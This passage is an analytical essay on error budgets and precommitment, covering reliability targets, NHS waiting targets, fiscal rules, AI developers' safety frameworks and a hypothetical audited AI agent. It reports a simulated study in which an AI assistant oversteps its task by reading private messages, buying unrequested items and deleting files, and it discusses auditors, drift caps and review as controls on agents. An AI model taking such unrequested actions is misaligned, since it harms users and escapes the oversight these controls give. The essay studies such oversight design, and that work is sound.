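- at 99.5%: 0.005 × 43,200 = 216 minutes

Lowering a reliability target from 99.9% to 99.5% makes the error budget five times as large, because permitted failure rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The same drop from 95% to 94.6% would enlarge the budget by only 8%. A request to relax a strict target therefore sounds much smaller than it is unless it includes the change in permitted failure.

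Google advises against a target of 100% because changes to a service are the main cause of outages, so a company that tolerated no failure could never update anything. A service can also be too reliable. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) describes Chubby, an internal Google system that failed so rarely that other teams came to depend on it completely, so when it did fail, their services failed too. Google responded by deliberately switching Chubby off in any quarter when real failures had not used up its error budget.

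### What stops when the budget is spent

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary online game whose developers release new code every day. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the company halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent bugs, until the game is back within its target. Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so the freeze removes the largest source of new errors.

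What the developers work on during the freeze depends on what caused the failures. They must work on reliability if their own bug or mistake used up the budget. They may keep building features if the fault lay in the company's network, or with another team that has frozen its own releases, but the policy as written still keeps their release freeze in place.

Corrections to the error count can raise or lower it. Developers have to work on reliability if the company miscounted errors and so overlooked a missed target, but not if it counted errors that affected no users. The exemptions from the US PAYGO scorecards, by contrast, mostly removed costs.

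A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week error budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair, even if plenty of budget remains. The chief technology officer settles disputes about how the budget is calculated or what response is required. Google suggests that in a small company the same officer may also be responsible for the reliability target, in which case the person who sets the limit also makes the final decision on how much of it has been used.

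*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018), by other Google engineers, describes a more lenient policy. In its example, a service with a 99.9% target normally uses half its budget on background errors. Then a faulty update to another system makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That is equivalent to 30 minutes of complete failure, or about 70% of the monthly budget, so the service exceeds its budget. Releases still continue if engineers have found the cause and think it unlikely to recur. The policy blocks releases only if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody knows why.

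Under this policy, the 43.2-minute budget works more as an alarm than as a cap. That is partly unavoidable, because nobody can refuse an outage the way an auditor can refuse an AI agent's next departure from its plan.

Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) warn in *Good housekeeping for error budgets* that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up and cause a run of failures when releases resume. They suggest milder responses, such as raising the share of work devoted to reliability from 5% to 50% until the service recovers. They also prefer a rolling 30-day budget to one that resets each month, since a team that exceeds a monthly budget on the 28th could just wait for the reset.

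### When the target is wrong

If a team keeps missing its target, either the service or the target may need to change. Google offers a table for deciding what to do, based on whether the team met the target, how much routine manual work the service needs, and how satisfied its customers are.

| Target | Manual work | Customer satisfaction | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Low | High | Release faster, or move engineers to services that need them more |
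| Met | Low | Low | Tighten the target |
| Met | High | High | Reduce false alarms; otherwise loosen the target temporarily, or hand off manual work, and fix the service |
| Met | High | Low | Tighten the target |
| Missed | Low | High | Loosen the target |
| Missed | Low | Low | Make alerts more sensitive |
| Missed | High | High | Loosen the target |
| Missed | High | Low | Hand off manual work and fix the service |

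The table suggests loosening a target only when customers are satisfied. In the two rows that suggest tightening, the team has met its target but customers are dissatisfied. Missing a target is therefore not enough reason to relax it, and neither is heavy manual work, which leads to repairs or a tighter target when customers are unhappy.

Suppose a photo-sharing site has a 99.9% reliability target but achieves 99.7%, which is about 130 minutes of failure a month. If complaints and cancellations are no higher in bad weeks than in good ones, the company should relax the target, because the extra reliability would cost money and bring users little benefit. If complaints rise sharply in bad weeks, it should fix the site, however hard the target is to meet.

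The case for changing the target should therefore rest on evidence about users, not only on the team having missed it. Someone who hasn't seen the error account should judge what users need, as with the inventory of steps in the database migration.

Google suggests comparing the number of support tickets each day with the error budget lost that day. In its example, a service lost 10% of its budget on a day with five tickets and none on a day with 40. The first day may mean that the measurement counts errors users don't notice, and the second that it misses errors they do notice. In either case, the company may need to correct the measurement before it changes the target.

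Under Google's guidance, if a budget runs out and the people involved don't all agree to apply the policy, they return to the stage of approving it. This is a weak point, because they would be renegotiating just when the developers most want relief. Requiring new evidence about users at that stage would make it harder to reopen the policy merely because it had started to constrain developers.

Customer satisfaction is also poor evidence about rare disasters. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe an automatic system that cuts the computing resources reserved for a service when it appears not to need them. In 2021, faulty data led it to schedule far too large a cut for a critical service. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and users had no reason to complain until the cut caused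 a major outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that the error budget must be zero for some losses that Google's products now face, such as privacy breaches and lost data.

### What companies do in practice

There is better evidence on how many companies set reliability targets than on how they change them. In 2020, McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 people in the industry and found that 46% used service level objectives. Of those who did, more than half rarely or never reviewed them. A quarter said they reviewed targets when management demanded it, 20% because of user behaviour and 12% after exceeding an error budget. A review can tighten a target as well as loosen it, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how often teams relaxed a target because they had missed it.

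More recent figures come from companies that sell monitoring tools, and they measure different things. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) found that 24% of respondents' teams used service level objectives or error budgets to detect or limit slowdowns. The survey received 418 responses in the summer of 2025, according to APMdigest. Grafana Labs reports that 86% of organisations have service level objectives, but adds that most teams use them passively, for instance for reporting, so having a target evidently doesn't mean that a team stops work when it misses it.

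The evidence on whether companies enforce their error budgets is mainly anecdotal. In Google's podcast *The One With SLOs*, former Google engineer Alex Hidalgo says that the rule of halting features once the budget is used up is not how things work in the real world, because some teams, for example, don't control the code that is failing. His colleague Brian Singer has met companies that rejected reliability targets altogether because they thought they couldn't follow that rule. Both work for Nobl9, which sells software for managing such targets, so they mostly hear from companies that want help. They recommend reviewing each target on fixed dates, which would mean that at least some reviews don't happen just as a budget runs out.

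### The four-hour standard in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a public target of the same form. Under a standard set in 2010, hospitals should admit, transfer or discharge at least 95% of patients within four hours of arriving in accident and emergency (A&E), according to Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*. The NHS last met the standard over a full year in 2013–14, and by 2022–23 the share of patients dealt with in four hours had fallen to 70.8%.

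In January 2023 the NHS introduced the first of several lower interim targets. The results below come from the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), except the one for March 2025, which a health minister gave in a written answer to Parliament (Smyth, 2026, in *Accident and Emergency Departments*).

| Period | Target | Share allowed to wait longer | Result |
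|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 95% | 5% | 95.7% |
| March 2024 | 76% | 24% | 74.3% |
| March 2025 | 78% | 22% | 75% |
| March 2026 | 78% | 22% | 77.1% |
| 2028–29 | 85% | 15% | – |

When the NHS adopted its target of seeing 76% of patients within four hours, performance was about 71%. Lowering the target from 95% to 76% multiplied the permitted share of longer waits by almost five, much as lowering a reliability target from 99.9% to 99.5% multiplies permitted failures by five. The NHS still missed the 76% target, and then missed a 78% target two years running. In March 2025, it would have needed to see another 72,000 patients within four hours to reach 78%.

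The evidence about patients doesn't suggest that 95% was too strict. The share waiting 12 hours or more rose from around 3% before the pandemic to around 10% in 2025–26. People who wait that long are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, according to official statistics cited by the National Audit Office. Sicker patients may wait longer, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. But the target is being missed and patients are poorly served, and in that situation Google's table suggests repairing the service.

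The best defence of the interim targets is that a hospital at 70% may try harder to reach 76% than 95%. Performance improved by more than five percentage points between March 2023 and March 2026. The lower targets may have helped, but it is hard to tell because the NHS also spent £1.6 billion over two years on getting patients out of hospital sooner. The NHS kept 95% as its formal standard, so anyone can still measure the shortfall against it.

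Performance averaged only 74.9% across 2025–26, lower than in March 2026, partly because waits are usually longer in winter. Hospitals could also earn a share of £80 million for shorter waits that month, as the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026) pointed out. The 85% target will apply to a full-year average, which removes the reason to concentrate on one month.

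The national average also combines very different departments. In 2025–26, major emergency departments dealt with only 60.9% of patients within four hours, while centres for minor injuries dealt with at least 96%. More visits to those centres would raise the average even if no major department became faster. In September, NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of patients seen within four hours, but a record number can still be a low percentage when attendances are also at a record.

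### Relaxing a target for an AI agent

*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies error budgets to AI agents. If a company wants 99% of an agent's 2,000 decisions to be acceptable, the error budget is 20 bad decisions. The agent works more independently while much of the budget remains, and people review more of its decisions as the budget runs down.

Under this arrangement, relaxing the target also reduces review. Suppose the agent has made 18 of the 20 bad decisions its budget allows, so people are checking most of its work. If the company relaxes the target to 98.5%, the budget rises to 30 and the agent has 12 left. It regains much of its independence, although its record has not improved. The company should therefore keep review at the same level until the agent's record justifies a change.

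When the agent in the database migration has used 54 of its 60 drift points, the head of engineering might want to relax the target from 3 points per 100 steps to 4. That usage alone doesn't justify the change. The auditor could give reviewers a random sample of 20 departures, without telling them how many points remain, and ask which they would have approved. If they pick 18, mostly extra tests, the target is probably too strict or the charges too high, but if they pick only 5, the agent needs correcting.

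The reviewers should also look at some steps that were assigned no points, since those may include harmful actions that the auditor's scale overlooks. A heavy review workload is a separate problem, because a shortage of reviewers doesn't change how much drift is safe. Bhati counts human attention as its own budget, alongside money and risk.

A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence here, because nobody notices a skipped backup check until the company needs the backup. Some actions should not count against the drift budget. If each action outside the plan adds 5 points, a fresh cap of 60 would allow twelve of them, and one could be deleting the only copy of the customer records. The company should forbid that action outright, so that relaxing the target can never permit it.

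## Binding oneself in advance: precommitment

Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices. Someone who sets a cap and expects to want to raise it when it is nearly used up can try to make raising it impossible, or at least painful, while the cap is still easy to respect. Writing the promise down doesn't achieve this, because whoever wrote it can usually rewrite it. Governments have broken many of their own budget rules, and AI developers have revised safety promises as their models came closer to triggering them.

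### What makes a promise to oneself binding

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by having fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke will expect it to fight. Schelling later applied the idea to self-control. One of his examples is a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine addiction. A patient could write a letter confessing to the addiction, address it to someone who must never find out, and leave it with the clinic. The patient then took drug tests at random times, and the clinic posted the letter if a test was positive.

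The arrangement depends on the clinic holding the letter, because a patient who kept it at home could tear it up after a relapse.

The social theorist Jon Elster set out conditions for self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. For Elster, a decision binds a person only if it makes a particular later choice more likely through some process in the outside world. A private resolution doesn't qualify, and neither does a step that only adds to the person's options.

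If the head of engineering writes "I will not raise the cap above 60" into the migration plan, that is only a resolution. It would be a precommitment if the agent's access to the database expired at 60 points and only the customer who owns the data could renew it.

Elster had treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he doubted the comparison. People who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents and successors, not themselves. A society also has nobody outside it who, like Ulysses's crew, can hold it to its constitution if enough of its members want to ignore or amend it.

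The same doubts apply to a cap on an AI agent's drift. The managers who write the cap may mainly be restricting a project team, while they remain free to change the cap themselves. But a company has one advantage over a society, because it can give an outsider the power to enforce the limit, for instance by promising it to a customer in a contract.

### Commitment against flexibility

Binding oneself has a drawback, because nobody knows in advance what will happen. Amador, Werning and Angeletos analysed this trade-off for government borrowing in 2006. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) extended their model.

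A government observes how badly the country needs extra spending, a need written as θ, and decides how much to borrow, b. Society wants it to maximise

θU(b) + δV(b)

where U is the value of spending now, V is the country's position afterwards, and δ is the ordinary discount on the future. The government instead maximises

θU(b) + βδV(b)

with β between 0 and 1, so it gives the future too little weight and borrows too much. This doesn't require unusually bad politicians. A party that may lose office values spending more while it controls the money. The same bias can also arise when a government combines the wishes of citizens who each plan consistently but differ in how patient they are.

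No borrowing rule gets the best result every time, because the government is biased and only it knows θ. Society could leave the government alone if β were 1, or prescribe the right borrowing for every situation if a rule could depend on θ. Amador, Werning and Angeletos showed that, under certain assumptions about how needs vary, the best rule is a plain ceiling on the deficit. Some governments that reach the ceiling should borrow more and others less. The ceiling is set correctly when one more unit of borrowing would, on average, neither help nor harm the governments that reach it.

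That result assumes that a government can't exceed the ceiling. In Halac and Yared's model, the government can borrow any amount, and society can only penalise it afterwards, with a penalty that is limited in size and hurts both. They find that a rule should then impose either no penalty or the largest feasible one, because a medium penalty still does damage but deters fewer governments than the largest one. Under a further assumption about how needs vary, which many common distributions satisfy, the best rule is again a deficit ceiling, with the largest feasible penalty for any breach.

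A ceiling can be good even if some governments break it. Halac and Yared show that this is true only when the available penalties are weak and very large needs are fairly rare.

A simplified version of the migration shows why. Suppose an ordinary job should use 60 drift points and a hard one 90, but only the head of engineering can tell whether a job is hard. Under pressure to deliver, the head of engineering always wants 30 points more than is right for the company, so 90 or 120. The company and the head of engineering each suffer a loss equal to the square of the gap between the actual total and the one they prefer, divided by 100. The heaviest penalty the company can impose is a month's halt to all the department's AI projects, which is a loss of 16 for each of them.

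| | Cap of 80 | Cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | Uses 80; company loses 4 | Uses 60; company loses nothing |
| Hard job | Uses 80; company loses 1 | Uses 120; company loses 9, plus 16 from the penalty |

The head of engineering never breaks the cap of 80, because even on a hard job the gap of 40 costs 16, no more than the penalty. Under the cap of 60, the gap on a hard job would be 60 and cost 36, so the head of engineering breaks the cap and pays 16 instead. If a share h of jobs are hard, the company loses 4 − 3h on average with the looser cap and 25h with the tighter one. The tighter cap is therefore better if fewer than one job in seven is hard, even though it is broken on every hard job.

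With a harsher penalty of 25, the head of engineering would respect a cap of 70 on every job. If one job in ten is hard, the company would lose 1.3 on average, compared with 2.5 under the old penalty and a cap of 60. This matches Halac and Yared's finding that breaches stop being worthwhile once penalties are strong enough. They also conclude that a country should tighten its limits when it improves its enforcement.

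The model assumes that society will impose the penalty it announced, but Congress didn't impose the PAYGO cuts. For a real cap, the largest feasible penalty is the largest one that the cap-setter would still impose when it came due.

### How often governments keep their rules

The number of countries with fiscal rules rose from seven in 1990 to 92 in 2015. Halac and Yared cite a 2018 International Monetary Fund estimate, made before the pandemic, that governments comply with the limits about half the time. Breaches are more common in countries with weak legal and political institutions, under strict limits and after bad budget shocks.

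The rules may still have an effect even with a 50% compliance rate. Halac and Yared point to evidence that they deter overborrowing, and a government that breaks its limit by a little may still have borrowed less than it would have without one. Compliance is weak evidence that a rule works, since a government in a boom may meet its limit without trying. But the model supports tolerating breaches only when they are fairly uncommon, and a 50% breach rate is hard to reconcile with that.

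The penalties are often informal. European Union countries that broke their limits paid interest rates on their debt that were, on average, 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher than those of countries that complied, although lenders may have had other reasons to distrust them. A breach can also set a precedent. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration kept ignoring it despite criticism. The single breach did lasting damage because the rule had survived mainly through governments expecting one another to keep it.

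### Rules that put off the decision

People who write their own rules may also choose ones that restrict nothing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through the same scripted day of travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

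The first group (34 users) approved or denied every action. For the second group (44 users), an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the user. The third group (35 users) set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

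| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

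The rules explain much of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. A person had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

An "ask" rule does not bind the user by Elster's standard, because when the request arrives the user can still say yes or no, as they could without the rule. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in similar cases. Their "ask" rules then sent them 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

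"Ask" was a reasonable choice for some categories. "Delete something" covered both a duplicate itinerary that the user wanted gone and an old timesheet that the assistant should not touch, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited it. Committing to "never" in advance did no harm when a category contained only unwanted actions, but otherwise it blocked necessary ones too. The ten "never" rules for private data, where every attempt was overreach, blocked 20 overreaching actions and nothing useful. The other six blocked 11 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones.

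Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private data. They couldn't know that every request in that category would be overreach. If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 40%, roughly as much as the group with automated review.

The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved so many requests. Those who distrusted a category most could ban it, which left more permissive users to answer the requests and pushed up the approval rate. But the standing-rules group blocked less overreach even when its automatic refusals are included, so this can't be the whole explanation. The designs also differed in several ways, including who made the first decision, when they made it and how broad each rule was. Yan's comparison of three complete systems therefore doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

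Another weakness is that Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules. The day was also simulated, in about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. A longer trial might make "ask" look worse still, since people who answer many requests tend to approve them with less thought.

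People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so a head of engineering's feeling of being in charge of an agent is little reassurance. "At 60 points, ask the head of engineering" is also an "ask" rule. It has some value because it guarantees that someone will look at the request, but it doesn't determine the answer. "At 60 points, stop, unless a new inventory shows more steps to do" decides most cases in advance and still allows a higher cap for the one kind of surprise that would justify it.

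### The safety promises of AI developers

AI developers have tried precommitment on a larger scale by publishing safety frameworks, in which they state what dangerous capabilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Although these thresholds aren't running totals, a company gets closer to them as its models improve. It can respond by strengthening its safeguards or by changing the framework.

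Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its central promise, that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same.

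The company has revised the policy eight times since. These are the changes that gave it more room:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; one threshold becomes a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and preparation | Frequent tests were rushed; the capability did not need stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
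| May 2025 | Security need not withstand sophisticated insiders at safety level 3 | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at that level |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of competitors | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |
| April 2026 | A threshold about doubling AI progress refers to progress itself, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
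| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace doesn't meet that threshold, however much AI contributes | The threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself |

Other revisions made the policy stricter. The 2024 version added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 (February 2026) introduced regular public risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

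Anthropic changed several of its commitments just as the old wording began to matter. It lengthened the testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late. It narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025 and put level 3 protections into effect for a new model later that month. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it dropped the promise to pause.

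This timing doesn't prove bad faith. A delay of three days did no harm, and better tests may well be worth a longer wait. The two redefinitions of the AI research threshold in 2026 are harder to judge. The April clarification settled on the more permissive reading, which requires the pace of progress to double. That is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on things like computing power. The July change excluded a further case, in which AI does much of the work but progress from other sources is slowing.

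Anthropic was close to the threshold by then. In its public August 2026 risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of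 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold could have kept redefining it. But meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it would have under the old policy. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model, or if all the competitors near that level can make a strong case that their models are safe. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, the case it considers likely enough to plan for.

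### Are the reasons good enough?

Anthropic describes the February 2026 change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the paused developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", and Semafor reports that a board member argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

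The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some conclude that no AI developer's safety commitments are worth anything, and ask why any other company should make a promise if Anthropic can't keep one.

The argument about competitors may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when several other companies were already building similar models. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. If competition justifies withdrawing the promise, the promise never covered the case people cared about. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and before the situation it feared had arisen, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it later.

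The old policy also gave no outside party the power to hold Anthropic to it. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish each new version with a record of the differences, so critics can see what changed but can't stop it.

A company can still slow down without having promised to. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This suggests that one company can pause briefly on its own, but because the delay was voluntary, the company can end it whenever it likes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. A law would supply the outside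 enforcement that the company's own policy lacked, and it would bind competitors too.

### Writing the exception in advance

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

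Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI's clause has an advantage over rewriting a promise later, because everyone knows beforehand what could trigger it. The trigger, a competitor's release, is also a public event that OpenAI can't cause by falling behind on its own safety work. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the adjustment is safe.

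The clause could also lead several developers to weaken their safeguards. Suppose four developers have such a clause, each with safeguards rated 10, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 5. Each of the four could drop to 6 and still be more protective than the fifth. Each might also judge, correctly, that its own adjustment adds little to the world's total risk. But together they would have weakened the safeguards on four more models by 40%, and assessing each adjustment separately would not reveal the combined increase in risk.

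A company with several AI agents may face the same problem if it lets one team exceed its drift cap because another team already has. It would be safer to tie any exception to facts about the job itself and to have the auditor add up the exceptions across teams.

The company will also sometimes need to change what counts as drift while a job is running, much as Anthropic redefined its research threshold. The new definition may be better, but it should apply only from the agent's next job onward, so that the head of engineering has nothing to gain from redefining drift just to get this migration finished.

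## Giving the budget to an independent holder

A company that doubts its managers will respect a drift cap can have someone else keep the account. Governments do something similar when they set up independent bodies to check their budgets, advise on emissions or set interest rates. Some of these bodies can only record what happens, others can also recommend limits, and a few can refuse what the government wants. Only a body with the power to refuse can stop a government determined to exceed a cap, and only as long as the government can't easily replace its members.

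### Recording, advising and refusing

Fiscal councils, such as the Congressional Budget Office in the United States, are independent bodies that check public finances. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, publishes the official budget forecasts and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own fiscal targets, but it can't block a budget.

A body that only keeps records can still influence a government. In September 2022, British ministers announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The government's borrowing costs jumped, and it abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. The missing forecast was only one cause of the jump, but in 2024 Parliament passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any very large tax or spending measure, even if ministers don't ask it to.

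Independent figures are also easier to trust than those of a government that wants to look successful. McGregor, Swales and Winning, in *The Committee on Climate Change*, give an example of the interference that independent bodies face. In December 2008, Britain's Home Office published knife-crime statistics early, against the advice of the Office for National Statistics, which thought people could easily misread them. The Home Office later apologised.

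The Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament each year on the UK's emissions and recommends the level of each five-year carbon budget. In February 2025 it recommended that emissions fall to 87% below their 1990 level by 2040, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). The decision was Parliament's, and MPs approved the new budget in June 2026 against Conservative and Reform opposition, according to Holder's *A decisive moment* (2026). That month, the committee also found that the government was cutting emissions too slowly, and in September MPs called the committee's chief executive to give evidence, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). The committee has no power to order ministers to speed up.

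Central banks have more power. The British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee chooses the interest rate that it thinks will meet it. A chancellor who wants cheaper loans before an election can't normally order a rate cut. If inflation is too far from the target, the Bank's governor must write to the chancellor to explain why. McGregor and colleagues call the Climate Change Committee the "inverse" of the Monetary Policy Committee, because it advises on the goal but doesn't control the means.

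The auditor in the database migration is closer to the Monetary Policy Committee, because the auditor can refuse the agent's next action. An auditor who could only keep records would note the sixty-first point. One who could also advise could object to it, but the agent would still go ahead.

### Why the holder should be stricter than the company

Independence alone may not change the decision. As the model of two lenders showed, a second approver who weighs the same costs and benefits as the first reaches the same answer.

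The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested a way round this problem for central banks. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does.

In this argument, workers and employers agree on wages before the central bank acts. Once wages are fixed, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so a bank that shares society's goals will be tempted to create some. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

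A simple version of the model shows how a stricter banker helps. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expect, and s an economic shock that reduces employment. Employment then differs from its normal level by

g = π − πᵉ − s

Suppose that society wants no inflation and would like employment to be 2 points above normal. Its loss is π² + (g − 2)². The banker minimises wπ² + (g − 2)² instead, where w is the extra weight on inflation. Once people have formed their expectations, the banker's best choice is

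π = (πᵉ + s + 2) / (1 + w)

People expect this on average, so average inflation is 2/w. If shocks of +2 and −2 are equally likely, the results are:

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock that reaches employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 75% | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 100% | 8 |

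The best weight in this example is a little over 3. A banker who cares only about inflation does nothing to protect jobs when a shock hits, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal weight is large but finite.

An auditor with the power to decide on raises could work in the same way. Suppose the auditor weighs the harm from drift three times as heavily as the company does. The last 30 points of the migration would cause 36 of harm, so the auditor values finishing at 100 − 3 × 36 = −8 and refuses the raise. The company then loses 72 on this job instead of 8, but planners learn that they can't get a 90-point plan approved by calling it a 60-point plan. If the agent needed only 5 more points, the auditor would value finishing at 100 − 3 × 6 = 82 and agree to the raise. An auditor who cared only about drift would refuse even this smaller raise.

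*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that, in the basic model, a government would correct the bias better by giving the bank a lower inflation target than by appointing a stricter banker. In the example, a banker with society's weights and a target of −2% would produce zero inflation on average and still absorb half of each shock, reducing society's loss to 6. The equivalent for the migration would be to tell an ordinary auditor that the cap is 50 when the company can tolerate 60.

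A lower target works if the temptation to exceed it is steady. Herrendorf and Lockwood show in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that a strict banker can still help if the temptation varies and the bank's instructions can't cover every case. Pressure to exceed a drift cap probably varies, since only some jobs have a launch date.

### Can the government just overrule the bank?

A legislature that creates a central bank can also abolish it. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes the objection that the bank is therefore a "mere veil". On this view, the bank's independence is an illusion because the government would overrule it as soon as the two truly disagreed.

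Rogoff argues that overruling a central bank takes time. A legislature has to hold hearings and debates, and surprise inflation helps some people but hurts others, such as lenders, who have a reason to use every chance to delay. Even a short delay is useful if surprise inflation has only short-term effects, because the temptation may have passed by the time the law changes. Rogoff admits that economists had no fully satisfactory theory of these delays.

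The migration lasts six weeks, so if replacing the auditor takes three months, the head of engineering can't do it in time to save this job. But if it takes only an afternoon, the head of engineering can get around a refusal by replacing the auditor. The company could also give someone the drift would harm, such as the customer who owns the data, a right to object before it replaces the auditor.

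### Delegating carbon policy

Climate policy has a similar problem with promises. *Time Inconsistent Environmental Policy and Optimal Delegation* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) considers a government that announces a high carbon tax to encourage companies to invest in clean technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes, and the clean plants will stay open. Companies expect this, so they don't invest.

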